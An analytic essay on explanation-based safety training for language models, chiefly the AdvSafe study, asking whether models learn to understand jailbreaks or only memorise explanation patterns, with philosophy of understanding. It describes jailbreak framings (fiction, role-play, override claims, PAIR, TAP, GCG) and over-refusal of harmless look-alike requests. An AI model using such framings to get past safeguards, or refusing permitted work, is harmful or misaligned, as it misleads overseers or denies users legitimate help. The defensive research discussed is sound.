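# Do models trained to explain attacks understand threats or memorise explanations?

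## Safety training, jailbreaks and the question

Explanation training is a method for making language models refuse harmful requests. The model is trained on examples that pair a deceptive request with a short analysis of what the request aims at, how its wording hides this, and why the model should refuse. Researchers who use the method hope that the model will learn to understand the threat, and so recognise it even when it is disguised in ways the training examples didn't cover. But the model may only learn to write this kind of analysis when a prompt looks suspicious. Both would produce refusals with convincing explanations, so those refusals alone can't show which the model has learned.

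### Refusal training and its failures

A language model is first trained to predict text, which does not teach it to decline requests. Developers add this behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples of what they want it to do. In refusal training, the most common kind of safety fine-tuning, the examples are harmful prompts followed by a brief apology and a refusal, usually mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. Training lowers −log p(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the refusal, so the model gives the refusal a higher probability. Nothing in this formula represents what makes the prompt harmful, so the model learns about that only insofar as it helps to predict the reply.

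A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give harmful help it would normally refuse. It usually presents the request within a framing such as a role-play, a hypothetical case or a claim that new instructions override the old ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a successful jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse when only the framing has changed.

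Researchers measure resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an answer judged unsafe. The judge is usually another language model, and judges differ. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a second model re-judge 400 answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard had labelled. The two judges agreed on 361, but Llama Guard had called only 62 of the answers unsafe, and the second judge called 26 of those safe. A gap of a few points between two training methods may therefore mean very little.

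It matters a great deal which attacks go into the test. An in-distribution test uses prompts of the same kind as the training examples; an out-of-distribution test uses prompts that differ in kind. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, gave refusal training to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 illegal instructions and 30,000 ordinary requests. Plain harmful requests, the kind it had trained on, then succeeded 3.5% of the time. Four families of jailbreak that were absent from the training data succeeded between 45.5% and 92% of the time. More data did not reliably help. Compared with a model trained on 800 illegal instructions and 2,500 ordinary requests, the model with the larger set did better on plain requests and worse on three of the four jailbreak families. (An attack is out-of-distribution only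 relative to some training set. The same jailbreaks would be familiar ground for a model whose training examples were themselves jailbreaks, a point worth remembering when comparing methods.)

These failures may not be due to a lack of knowledge. When Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and scored only the safest, the four rates fell to between 5% and 32%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed from its original training on text, but that refusal training had failed to bring it out consistently. This test is generous because, if the draws are independent, a model that refuses a given attack only one time in twenty will refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time. Still, the result suggests that the model was able to refuse these attacks and that the disguise kept it from doing so.

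A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much, since one that refuses everything scores zero. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes it as a common side effect of safety training, which reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals. Developers count it as a fault. Anthropic states in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. A user who says they are building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and wants its volume in order to buy enough explosive, should get a refusal. A user who only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that radius should get the formula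 and the number, and OpenAI marks a refusal of that question as a violation. Both prompts contain the word "bomb" and call for the same arithmetic, but only the first user states a plan to build one.

### From refusals to explanations

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) was the first prominent use of these traces in safety training. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI instead taught the model the rules directly. It first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave the model prompts along with the relevant rules, collected traces that cited the rules, removed the rules from the input and fine-tuned the model on the rest, so that it learned to recall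 the rules without being shown them. Next, it used reinforcement learning, with a second model that could see the rules scoring the answers. OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

OpenAI's model produced its own training examples. Other groups used a stronger reasoning model as a teacher for a weaker student model, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes. The teacher receives a prompt and the rules that apply to it, then writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and the student trains on both. *STAR-1* (2025) uses the same method with eight categories of harm and a tailored policy for each.

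The next step was to make the attack itself the subject of the trace. AdvSafe, the method of Shen and colleagues, gives the teacher a successful jailbreak instead of a rulebook and instructs it to identify the hidden aim, explain the disguise and derive the grounds for refusing. Shen and colleagues present this as an advance on the "superficial memorization of refusal patterns", and they call what the student gains "intrinsic threat comprehension". In May 2026, Anthropic reported a parallel finding on a different problem, misbehaviour by AI systems that act on their own. Demonstrations of good conduct were often insufficient, and one of the interventions that worked best was teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others.

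So there is some reason to expect explanations to teach more than bare refusals do. But consider what the student is actually optimising. With *r* for the trace, training now lowers −log p(*r*, *y* | *x*), which splits into two parts:

−log p(*r* | *x*) − log p(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The first part of the loss rewards the student for producing the teacher's explanation given the prompt, and the second for producing the refusal given the explanation. Neither checks whether the explanation is true of the prompt. The training prompts are all successful attacks, so an explanation that claims a hidden danger is always right about that. A student could lower its loss by working out what is dangerous about each prompt, but it could also lower it a long way by learning which kinds of explanation usually follow prompts with certain surface features.

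Researchers in this field worry that a model's reasoning may not affect its answer. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four openly available reasoning models and scored both the reasoning traces and the answers for harmfulness. Most traces stayed safe throughout, and when a trace did turn harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. They conclude that safety reasoning often serves as a "rubber stamp" for a response already settled. The evidence for that is indirect. The prompts were all plainly harmful, so sound reasoning would also go straight to a refusal. If anything, the fact that answers turned harmful along with the traces suggests that the two are connected. The experiment does show that a safe-looking trace followed by a refusal is not enough by itself to determine whether the reasoning or the decision to refuse came first.

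### Two hypotheses and a pair of screenplays

Suppose that after explanation training, a student model refuses most jailbreaks and explains each one clearly. There are two hypotheses about what it has learned: either it understands the threats or it has memorised explanations.

According to the threat-understanding hypothesis, a model trained to explain attacks has learned what makes a request harmful. Threat understanding here means the ability to identify the harmful element, keep track of it when the wording changes and use it in new cases. Models can have this ability to different degrees. The term does not refer to consciousness or inner experience.

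According to the explanatory-pattern hypothesis, the student has learned to respond to surface cues in the prompt, such as a fictional frame or a ban on warnings, with a familiar kind of explanation followed by a refusal. The explanation may be fluent and, for a real attack, correct, but it does not depend on what makes the prompt an attack.

Two requests show where these differ. The *fraud-manual request* comes from Shen and colleagues' training data. Someone claims to be co-writing a film about cybercrime and asks for a monologue in which a crooked security consultant teaches an apprentice to defraud people on freelancing websites. The speech must be technically accurate, explain the scheme step by step and carry no disclaimer. The teacher model's trace identifies usable knowledge of real fraud as the harm and the screenplay as the disguise, states that harmful content stays harmful inside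 a story, and ends with a polite refusal and an offer to help with another creative project.

In the *fraudster-scene request*, a screenwriter working on much the same film asks for the scene in which the apprentice realises what her mentor does for a living. The scene should show his charm and her unease, and end with her deciding to stay against her better judgment. The screenwriter doesn't ask how the fraud is done and doesn't need to know. This is a harmless look-alike, which is a harmless request that shares the wording, topic or framing of a harmful one.

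The large developers' published rules support treating the two differently. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it "as a shield", and OpenAI forbids detailed, actionable steps for illicit activities. A scene about a swindler that contains no method of swindling gives neither company a reason to object. The fraud-manual request is more debatable, because a flat refusal may not be the best reply. Under the approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 and describes in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a model tries to be as helpful as the safety limits allow, which might mean writing the monologue and leaving the method vague. A refusal is acceptable here because it is the response specified in the student's training data.

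Both hypotheses predict that the student will refuse the fraud-manual request and produce the same trace. If the student understands the threat, it will detect the fraud instructions and so explain that the film is a cover for them. If it has learned an explanatory pattern, it will give the same explanation because the prompt combines crime, fiction and a ban on disclaimers. Testing more attacks of this type will not distinguish the hypotheses, and neither will reading the traces more closely.

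The fraudster-scene request may separate them. A student that understands threats can find no usable instructions in it and has no reason to refuse, so it should write the scene. A student that has learned an explanatory pattern may respond to the film and the fraudster as it did before, report a harmful aim hidden under the fiction, and refuse. That explanation would be false, which would help distinguish the two students in a way that the earlier, true explanation did not. Shen and colleagues report no such test. They do show that their students keep most of their ability in mathematics and science, but exam questions look nothing like jailbreaks, so even a student that relied entirely on surface cues would have no reason to refuse them.

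Neither writing the fraudster scene nor refusing it would show conclusively whether the student understands the threat. A student could recognise that the scene is harmless and still refuse, if training had rewarded refusal too heavily. It could also write the scene for a poor reason. The fraud-manual request demands steps and forbids disclaimers, while the fraudster-scene request does neither, so a student that relied on those two features would handle both correctly without understanding fraud. A tester can check for this by changing which request has the features. The screenwriter might ask for a step-by-step outline of how the tension builds, with no disclaimers, and still want nothing a criminal could use. The fraudster might ask for the scheme without demanding steps or forbidding disclaimers. A student that understands the threat should still help the screenwriter and refuse the fraudster,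 because only the fraudster is asking for usable instructions.

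## How models are trained to explain attacks

Several research groups have trained models to analyse a request before answering it, but they differ in what the analysis should contain. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, train a model to state the intent behind an instruction and then respond. They report that no attack they tried succeeded more than half the time, and that the intents their model wrote also helped protect models without this training. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a model to follow a longer routine of identifying the jailbreak strategy, working out the core intent and checking that intent against a safety policy.

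In AdvSafe, published in August 2026, Shen and colleagues retrained their student model with parts of the explanation missing, which directly tests what the explanation contributes.

### How AdvSafe makes its training examples

The training examples start as 1,000 harmful requests from *STAR-1*, which an automated attacker rewrote until each one drew a harmful answer from DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model. The same model then serves as the teacher. It receives each successful attack again, with instructions to identify the hidden aim, explain how the request disguises it, work out the grounds for refusing, and give only the refusal in its visible answer. Shen and colleagues keep the reasoning as the trace and the visible answer as the refusal. The traces are short, averaging 205 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

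The teacher's instructions label the text as the "Jailbreak Prompt Used", whereas the student sees only the prompt. The teacher may well need that label, since the same attack had just worked on it. Explaining a text already labelled as an attack may therefore take a different skill from recognising an attack without the label.

Both traces that Shen and colleagues print carry over something from the teacher's instructions. The first, for the fraud-manual request, includes the words "the user wants me to analyze a jailbreak prompt", although the user in the student's version of the conversation has asked for a monologue. The second, for a role-play request for dangerous ways to lose weight, copies the teacher's three instructions as headings. It later includes a reminder that the output should contain no labels and no JSON, a data format that nobody in the student's conversation has mentioned.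 Nothing in the prompt could lead a student to these sentences, so it can only learn them as part of how such traces are written. It is hard to tell how common they are. The second trace is probably an outlier, since it runs to more than 400 words and Shen and colleagues put the 99th percentile of trace length at 332 tokens, but the first is of ordinary length.

Training is ordinary fine-tuning with the loss given earlier for traces and refusals, summed over tokens. The two printed refusals have only about 57 and 35 words, so the trace supplies most of the tokens, and most of the training signal is for writing the analysis. Shen and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They made five passes through the data, which took an hour or less on a single GPU.

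### Which part of the training does the work

The main student is a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and weak safety training. Shen and colleagues tested it on four public collections of harmful prompts: HarmBench, StrongREJECT, AdvBench and WildJailbreak. The first three contain mostly plainly worded requests, while WildJailbreak contains mostly disguised ones. The average attack success rate across the four fell from 66.70% to 6.66%.

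They also trained the same student in other ways, and the comparison is more informative than the headline result.

| Training prompts | Content of the trace | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 66.70% |
| Attacks | No trace, only the refusal | 62.64% |
| Attacks | Full explanation by the student itself | 62.05% |
| Attacks | Explanation with one of its three parts removed | 30.11% to 33.77% |
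| Plain harmful requests | One fixed sentence | 27.41% |
| Attacks | Full explanation by a different large model, Qwen3-235B | 25.98% |
| Plain harmful requests | Full explanation by DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 21% |
| Attacks | Full explanation by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.66% |

Training the student on successful attacks paired with bare refusals achieved almost nothing. Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the explanations and not from exposure to the attacks, which is right but incomplete. A reasoning model writes a trace at test time whatever its training examples looked like, and refusals alone don't show it what to write there. The scoring may make this worse, because Llama Guard judged the traces as well as the answers. A student that works through harmful detail in its reasoning and then declines could still count as a failure.

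*STAR-1* suggests that bare refusals are sometimes more effective. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on plain harmful requests with the traces removed, and the share of safe answers rose from 45.4% to 79.2%, compared with 93.3% when the traces were left in. Refusals alone therefore produced about 70% of the improvement in *STAR-1*, but only about 7% in AdvSafe.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the fixed sentence "I should not answer this question!" as the trace in 1,000 examples built from ordinary harmful questions, to measure how much safety training reduces reasoning ability. A model with 32 billion parameters went from 60.4% harmful answers to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The sentence contains no information about any threat, yet in the comparison by Shen and colleagues it reduced attack success against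 the student to 27.41%, slightly lower than any explanation with one of its three parts missing.

This comparison is confounded because the fixed sentence was paired with plain requests and the partial explanations with disguised attacks. A proper control would put the fixed sentence after the same 1,000 attacks. The 27.41% is also suspect, because much of the protection may have come from refusing anything that sounded bad. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained the same student with the fixed sentence, and the student's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from XSTest, which are worded to sound unsafe, rose from 1.2% to 43.6%.

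When Shen and colleagues removed the account of the disguise from the training traces, attack success on HarmBench rose from 14.25% to 53.00%. Removing the statement of the harm or the grounds for refusal raised it to almost the same level (53.50% and 52.75% respectively). If each part taught something separate, removing the account of the disguise should have done most damage on disguised prompts and little on plain ones like HarmBench's. Shen and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the parts complement one another. It could also be that removing any part makes a trace shorter or less coherent, and that the student needs a complete routine more than any particular content. Training a student on irrelevant traces of the same length would help separate these readings. AdvSafe does not include this test, although other researchers have tried irrelevant and corrupted traces in related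 settings.

A less prominent experiment may be more informative about disguises. Shen and colleagues gave the teacher the original requests from STAR-1 instead of the attacks built from them. Average attack success was roughly 21%, about 14 points higher than with the attacks. Most of the original requests had no disguise to explain, yet training on them still produced about three quarters of the full reduction in attack success. AdvSafe's distinctive feature, the analysis of deception, can therefore account for at most the remaining quarter, and some of that may come simply from training on prompts that look more like jailbreaks.

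### The comparison with earlier methods

AdvSafe's lead over other training methods looks very large, but part of it may come from how Shen and colleagues retrained the competitors. Their retrained STAR-1 model gave harmful answers to 47.60% of the StrongREJECT prompts. *STAR-1* reports that the same model, trained on the same data, gave safe answers to 99.0% of them, which is better than AdvSafe's 6.07% harmful. The untrained model scored about the same in both experiments, so the judging is unlikely to explain the difference.

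Shen and colleagues also got a weaker result for *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) than the paper reports. The method trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with the words "Let's think about safety first", and leaves the rest of the trace alone. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues report that harmfulness on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 10.4%, whereas Shen and colleagues found almost no effect, with a fall from 67.09% to 62.94%.

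Shen and colleagues are not alone in getting weak results from these two methods. Lee and colleagues retrained both and measured 47.92% harmful answers for the first and 64.86% for the second. Both groups used LoRA for their reruns, whereas the original STAR-1 experiments updated every weight in the model. The settings also favoured AdvSafe over the eight-token phrase. By Shen and colleagues' own figures, their student took about 625 update steps at a learning rate ten times higher than the one they used for the phrase, which got 100 steps. A model that has barely changed will of course behave much as it did before. (The arms that vary the trace on the same attacks escape this objection, since they share one set-up.)

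If the original result for the eight-token phrase is right, the improvement must come from knowledge that the model already had but failed to use, because eight tokens cannot teach a model anything about fraud or role-play. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about refusal training by sampling many answers to each attack. Explanation training could also work partly by getting the student to use an understanding of threats that it acquired long before it saw the teacher's explanations. Good performance after training would then be evidence that the student understands threats, but not that the explanations taught it to.

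### Teachers and students of different strengths

When Shen and colleagues trained the student on its own explanations of the attacks, average attack success fell only to 62.05%. It fell to 25.98% with explanations from Qwen3-235B and to 6.66% with those from DeepSeek-V3.2. Shen and colleagues infer that a weak model cannot analyse attacks deeply enough to produce useful lessons. If they are right, this would support the idea that the content of an explanation matters, because better analysis would train students better.

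But weak models can produce useful training data under other conditions. Lee and colleagues tell a student model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then have it write its own safety traces. They discard any response that Llama Guard marks unsafe, and mix in harmless prompts with the student's normal answers. This method reduced the same 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 57.0% to 40.2%, and the model refused only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. When Shen and colleagues reran the method, the average attack success rate was 31.33%, half the rate they got by training the model on its own explanations of attacks. The prompts may explain the difference. An attack strong enough to fool DeepSeek-V3.2 is hard for a much smaller model to explain, and if the small model's explanations were wrong, training on them would have taught it the same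 errors.

Another possible explanation for the gap between the two large teachers is that the student, which is derived from a DeepSeek model, learns more easily from traces in DeepSeek's style. Shen and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why some Qwen3 students lost more of their reasoning ability than the DeepSeek students did. They do not apply it to the comparison of teachers, where it seems just as relevant.

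The eight trained students' results do not track their general ability. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, ended with an average attack success rate of about 10%. A DeepSeek student with 14 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many, ended at about 21%, although it had started from a lower rate. The small model solved only 7% of the problems from a mathematics competition and lost ten points on school arithmetic during training, so it seems unlikely to understand threats better than the large one. A low attack success rate probably reflects, in part, how readily a model picks up the habit of refusing.

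### Attacks from outside the training data

To test whether the training generalises, Shen and colleagues applied five kinds of attack to the HarmBench requests. Four were not used to make the training data, and the fifth was their own automated attacker.

| Attack | Untrained student | After AdvSafe |
|---|---|---|
| HumanJB (jailbreaks written by people) | 39.88% | 0.40% |
| PAIR (a language model revises the prompt) | 38.75% | 1.25% |
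| TAP (the same, searching several branches) | 42.50% | 1.25% |
| GCG (a meaningless string added by optimisation) | 29.75% | 1.25% |
| The automated attacker from AdvSafe | 72.75% | 18.00% |

The near-zero figures need to be read with care because Shen and colleagues built the attack prompts against the untrained student and then reused them on the trained one, so they could not adapt to the defence. Their own attacker, which seems to have worked on the trained student directly, succeeded 18% of the time even though it was the most familiar of the five. It also needed more turns, 9.08 on average compared with 4.86. But no attempt could run past ten turns, and if failed attempts count as ten, much of this increase just reflects the lower success rate.

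Some of the four outside attacks are more like the training data than others. PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite a request in response to feedback, as was done to create the training attacks. GCG differs most, because it adds strings that mean nothing to a human reader. Yet the fixed sentence did nearly as well as AdvSafe against GCG, with 3.75% of attacks succeeding compared with 1.25% for AdvSafe. A student could therefore achieve most of the success on this unfamiliar attack without having seen any explanations.

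The untrained student gave harmful answers to 79.75% of the HarmBench requests with no attack, but to less than 43% under each of the four outside attacks. An attack should not make a model safer, so the two experiments probably scored the answers differently. Shen and colleagues ran the attacks in HarmBench's own software, which comes with its own judge. If that is the reason, the rates of about 1% are not comparable with the 14.25% that the trained student scored on the same requests without an attack.

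The second judge's ratings also cast doubt on the size of the improvement. Shen and colleagues took 252 requests on which Llama Guard had marked the untrained student's answer unsafe and the trained student's answer safe. The second judge also rated the trained student's answer safe in 246 cases, but it confirmed the change from unsafe to safe in only 146, mostly because it rated the untrained student's answer less harshly than Llama Guard had. So the trained student's answers to these requests do look safe, and the uncertainty is mainly about how dangerous the untrained student was. The second judge was a DeepSeek model, like the teacher, so it is a less independent check than it should be.

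### Harm or fiction

To examine what happens inside the student, Shen and colleagues took a single prompt, which asks for ways to send anonymous threats and presents this as a thought experiment for a novel. They estimated how strongly each word of the prompt influenced each word at the start of the trace. The untrained student's trace began with how it could help. Words that set up the fiction, such as "experiment" and "novel", influenced this opening most, while harmful words, such as "threat", had very little influence. The trained student's trace began with "Hmm, this is a complex request wrapped in a philosophical framing." The words "novel", "fiction" and "experiment" strongly influenced its first tokens, but their influence then dropped. Shen and colleagues interpret this as the student uncovering the intent of the prompt.

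The evidence fits another account at least as well. In both students, the words that signal fiction had the strongest influence at the start. Training changed the response to those words from accepting the fiction to being suspicious of it. The trained student's sentence identifies the fictional wrapping but doesn't mention a threat or any other harm. It also reuses, with two details changed, the opening of the teacher's trace for the fraud-manual request in the training data: "Hmm, this is a concerning request wrapped in creative writing."

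The student wrote "philosophical framing" where the teacher had "creative writing". The student's phrase is accurate for this prompt, so it was not just repeating a memorised explanation. But the phrase describes the disguise, and a student that reacted to any kind of fiction could write the same sentence about the fraudster-scene request, which hides nothing harmful. To support their interpretation, Shen and colleagues would need to run the analysis on harmless fiction too, and find that the student's attention and opening sentence are different there.

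AdvSafe's training data, like its tests, includes no harmless prompts that resemble attacks. All 1,000 examples pair an attack with a refusal, so none shows the student how to examine a suspicious prompt and conclude that it is harmless. *ARMOR* allows for this outcome. When a prompt is direct, its model states that no strategy is in use and judges the request on its merits. *AdvChain*, which proposes another way of training on safety reasoning, argues that models trained by existing methods to imitate flawless reasoning scripts do not learn to correct themselves, so a small early error can grow into either harmful help or needless refusal. If an AdvSafe student wrongly suspects a screenwriter in its first sentence, it has no training example that shows how to reverse that judgment.

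Shen and colleagues took their 1,000 harmful training requests from *STAR-1*, which had found signs of over-refusal in models trained on them. *STAR-1* responded by adding harmless variants of the requests. For instance, a request for help emailing a virus to a hated boss became a request for help emailing the boss a link about computer security. After filtering, 915 variants remained. Adding them to the training data raised the rate at which two models avoided needless refusal on XSTest from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the rate of safe answers to harmful prompts from 94.0% to 90.3%. Shen and colleagues did not add harmless variants to their own training data.

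## What it means to understand a threat

A person can know a single fact, such as that it is raining, without knowing why. Understanding seems to require several facts and some grasp of how they connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Bradford Skow, in which a person knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because they have no idea what acid has to do with the colour. Other philosophers think this standard is too strict, since most people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few could describe the chemistry. A reasonable compromise is that most people understand a little about why this happens and a chemist understands more.

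The same problem arises for a model that has learned to explain attacks. Suppose it writes that the fraud-manual request is harmful because it uses a film as a pretext for getting fraud instructions. That explanation is true, but like the sentence about the acid, its truth doesn't by itself show understanding.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, has given an influential account of what is missing. A person may believe that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but believe it only on somebody's word, with a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why it is right, the person must have the relationship between the reason and the conclusion under their control. Hills spells this out as a set of abilities, which carry over to the fraud-manual request fairly directly:

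1. Follow an explanation. The model can use someone else's account of why the monologue would be harmful.
2. Give the explanation. It can say in its own words that the speech would teach a working method of fraud.
3. Draw the same conclusion in a similar case. It sees the same harm when the request is for a poem or a training manual.
4. Draw a different conclusion when the reasons differ. It sees no such harm in the fraudster-scene request, which asks for no method.

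Explanation training practises the second ability directly. The other abilities have to come along with it, if they come at all.

Some critics doubt that abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that knowledge requires abilities too. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa holds that the abilities involved in understanding are those of ordinary scientific testing. Neither denies that someone who understands has these abilities, so a test for them is useful whether or not understanding is more than a kind of knowledge.

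Hills's last two abilities depend on knowing which changes matter. The philosopher Stephen Grimm explains this with a dependence map, a mental model of what depends on what in a system. A mechanic with a good map of how engines work can predict the effect of changing one part, even in an engine she has never seen.

A very simple map of the fraud-manual request has three variables, each either 1 or 0. Let *m* be 1 if the reply would contain a workable method of fraud, *f* be 1 if the request is framed as fiction, and *d* be 1 if it forbids disclaimers. Leaving aside who is asking, the harm *h* depends only on the method:

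*h*(*m*, *f*, *d*) = *m*

A student model that has learned an explanatory pattern might instead refuse whenever *f* and *d* are both 1. Under either rule, the model would refuse the fraud-manual request, where all three variables are 1, but the rules give different results for four of the eight combinations. One is a request for harmless fiction that forbids disclaimers. The other three are requests for a workable method that lack the fiction, the ban on disclaimers or both.

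If understanding consists of abilities, a teacher may be unable to pass it on in words. The classicist Myles Burnyeat argued that telling people what one understands does not give them understanding in the way that telling them a fact gives them knowledge. Others think understanding is easy to pass on in some cases. When a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener fully understands the delay, because they already know that traffic slows journeys. Similarly, a teacher's explanation might work well on a student model that already knows, from its original training on text, how fraud works and what fiction is for. A model without that background might learn little except the wording.

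### Aim, harm and concealment

Philosophers have mostly asked what kind of state understanding is, and less often what a person understands. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, observes that work on moral understanding has not explicitly addressed the second question, and that most of it assumes that what people understand is why something is the case. In an attack, there are at least three things to understand: the aim (what the requester wants the reply for), the route to harm (how the requested help would injure someone), and the concealment (how the wording hides the aim or the route).

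A model can understand one of these and miss the others, and their importance varies from request to request. In OpenAI's example of the spherical bomb, the arithmetic is harmless and nothing is hidden, so only the stated plan to buy explosive shows that the request is dangerous. In the fraud-manual request, the aim hardly matters and the route to harm is decisive, because an honest screenwriter who sent the same words would receive the same usable instructions, and anyone who saw the film could follow them. When an attack adds a meaningless string to a plain request, as GCG does, there is no cover story to interpret. To understand the concealment, the model only has to recognise that the string is irrelevant.

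Aims are probably the hardest of the three for a model to understand. A philosophical tradition running from Giambattista Vico to R. G. Collingwood holds that one valuable kind of understanding of other people comes only from reconstructing how things look to them. Critics reply that people too easily project their own concerns onto others. A model with a single message from a stranger has very little evidence for reconstructing the sender's perspective. At best, it can infer which aims would explain the wording, for instance by considering why a screenwriter would need the scheme to work in real life. The teacher in AdvSafe had more evidence, because its instructions labelled the prompt as a jailbreak.

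AdvSafe's instructions also cover the three objects unevenly. They call for grounds for refusing, which can include the route to harm, as when a trace mentions usable knowledge of real fraud. But a general statement that fiction does not excuse harmful content would satisfy the instruction too, and a student could learn that statement without learning anything about how a given piece of help leads to harm.

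Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, similarly separate objects of understanding, though they write about people. They worry that the managers who approve an AI system may rely on safety documents that look coherent, perhaps because an AI wrote them, but that nobody involved really understands. They list four things that a manager should understand, including the system in its setting and the argument that it is safe, and for each they propose tests of five abilities: to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They have not yet tried the tests on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests work. Still, two features of the design are worth borrowing. It scores each object separately, so a manager's ignorance of one shows even if they explain another well. It also tests whether someone can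 challenge and revise an explanation, which AdvSafe's training examples never require.

### An examiner, a student and a con artist

Three imaginary people help show what an account based on abilities implies. The first is an insurance examiner who picks out fraudulent claims very accurately but can't say how. Philosophers discuss a similar case, the chicken-sexer, who sorts chicks by sex but can't cite any grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers are willing to say the chicken-sexer knows a chick's sex, but find it much less plausible that someone could understand a subject without being able to explain it. Grimm disagrees and allows that a person can understand something without being able to put it into words.

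We can't tell from the examiner's accuracy alone whether she understands fraud. Her hunches may respond to inconsistencies between the damage and the story, which are what make the claims suspicious. Or they may respond to a typeface, because most of the fraudsters in her district use the same print shop. We could test this by giving her honest claims in that typeface and fraudulent ones in another. If she still sorts them correctly, it seems right to credit her with some understanding of fraud, although less than a colleague who can also explain it. We should test a model that refuses well but explains badly in the same way, and credit it with some understanding if it passes.

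A student might recite the textbook chapter on fraud, including definitions, typical signs and reasons why it is wrong, yet miss the fraud in every case file he is given. On Hills's account, he lacks most of what understanding requires, and it is doubtful that he could even give an explanation in his own words. Psychologists have found milder versions of this in most people. According to Frank Keil, people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be badly wrong. A sense of understanding and the fluency that goes with it are therefore poor evidence of actual understanding, even in humans.

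A con artist can understand fraud without objecting to it. He knows what his victims fear, which promises they will believe and where the money will go. He could explain all this in court, and he would recognise a rival's scheme at once. Some philosophers would say that he lacks moral understanding, because they think it includes an appropriate emotional response. They may be right that he doesn't understand why fraud is wrong, but it would be strange to say that he doesn't understand fraud, because a person can grasp a reason without being moved by it.

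A high attack success rate does not prove that a model fails to understand attacks, since it might understand an attack and still comply. A better test would be to have the model judge which requests are harmful in a set that also includes harmless ones.

### Can behaviour ever show understanding?

These verdicts all depend on what a person can do in suitable tests. A well-known objection to judging machines this way draws on two thought experiments.

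In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room, following an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back excellent answers. They conclude that somebody inside understands Chinese, but Searle does not understand a word. A year later the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an enormous table of inputs and replies. For any conversation it finds the matching entry and prints the stored reply. Combined, the examples support an argument of four steps:

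1. A system that produces replies by looking them up, or by following rules about the shapes of symbols, does not understand what it is replying to.
2. Such a system could in principle give exactly the replies that someone with understanding would give.
3. If two systems give the same replies and only one of them understands, then the replies cannot show which one it is.
4. Therefore behaviour can never show understanding.

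The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's own conclusion, which is stronger: running the right program is not enough for understanding. He argued that he could run any program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. If he is right, inspecting a model's internal computations would not reveal understanding any more than reading its answers would.

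The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole system of rules, notes and operator might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Several critics, including Block, reject this answer because they think the result would resemble two minds in one head, and we could infer nothing about the other mind from the English speaker's ignorance.

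Other critics concede that the room does not understand Chinese, but they attribute this to its lack of contact with the outside world. They argue that a robot that could see, cook and taste hamburgers might attach a meaning to the word "hamburger". Searle replied that cameras would only send more symbols into the room. This exchange has some bearing on threats, because whether instructions lead to injury depends on facts about the world, and a language model learns those mainly from text. But people also learn about most crimes by reading, and it would be odd to deny that a lawyer understands a type of fraud just because she has never met a victim.

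Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of, have a more useful answer here. Georges Rey objects to Searle that functionalism is also concerned with how a system gets from inputs to outputs. A functionalist can agree that Block's table understands nothing, because it has no inner states that stand for things in the world and combine to produce its replies. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a program that has such states, even if its replies are identical. So a functionalist can accept the argument that behaviour alone doesn't show understanding, and conclude that one should also examine a system's internal states.

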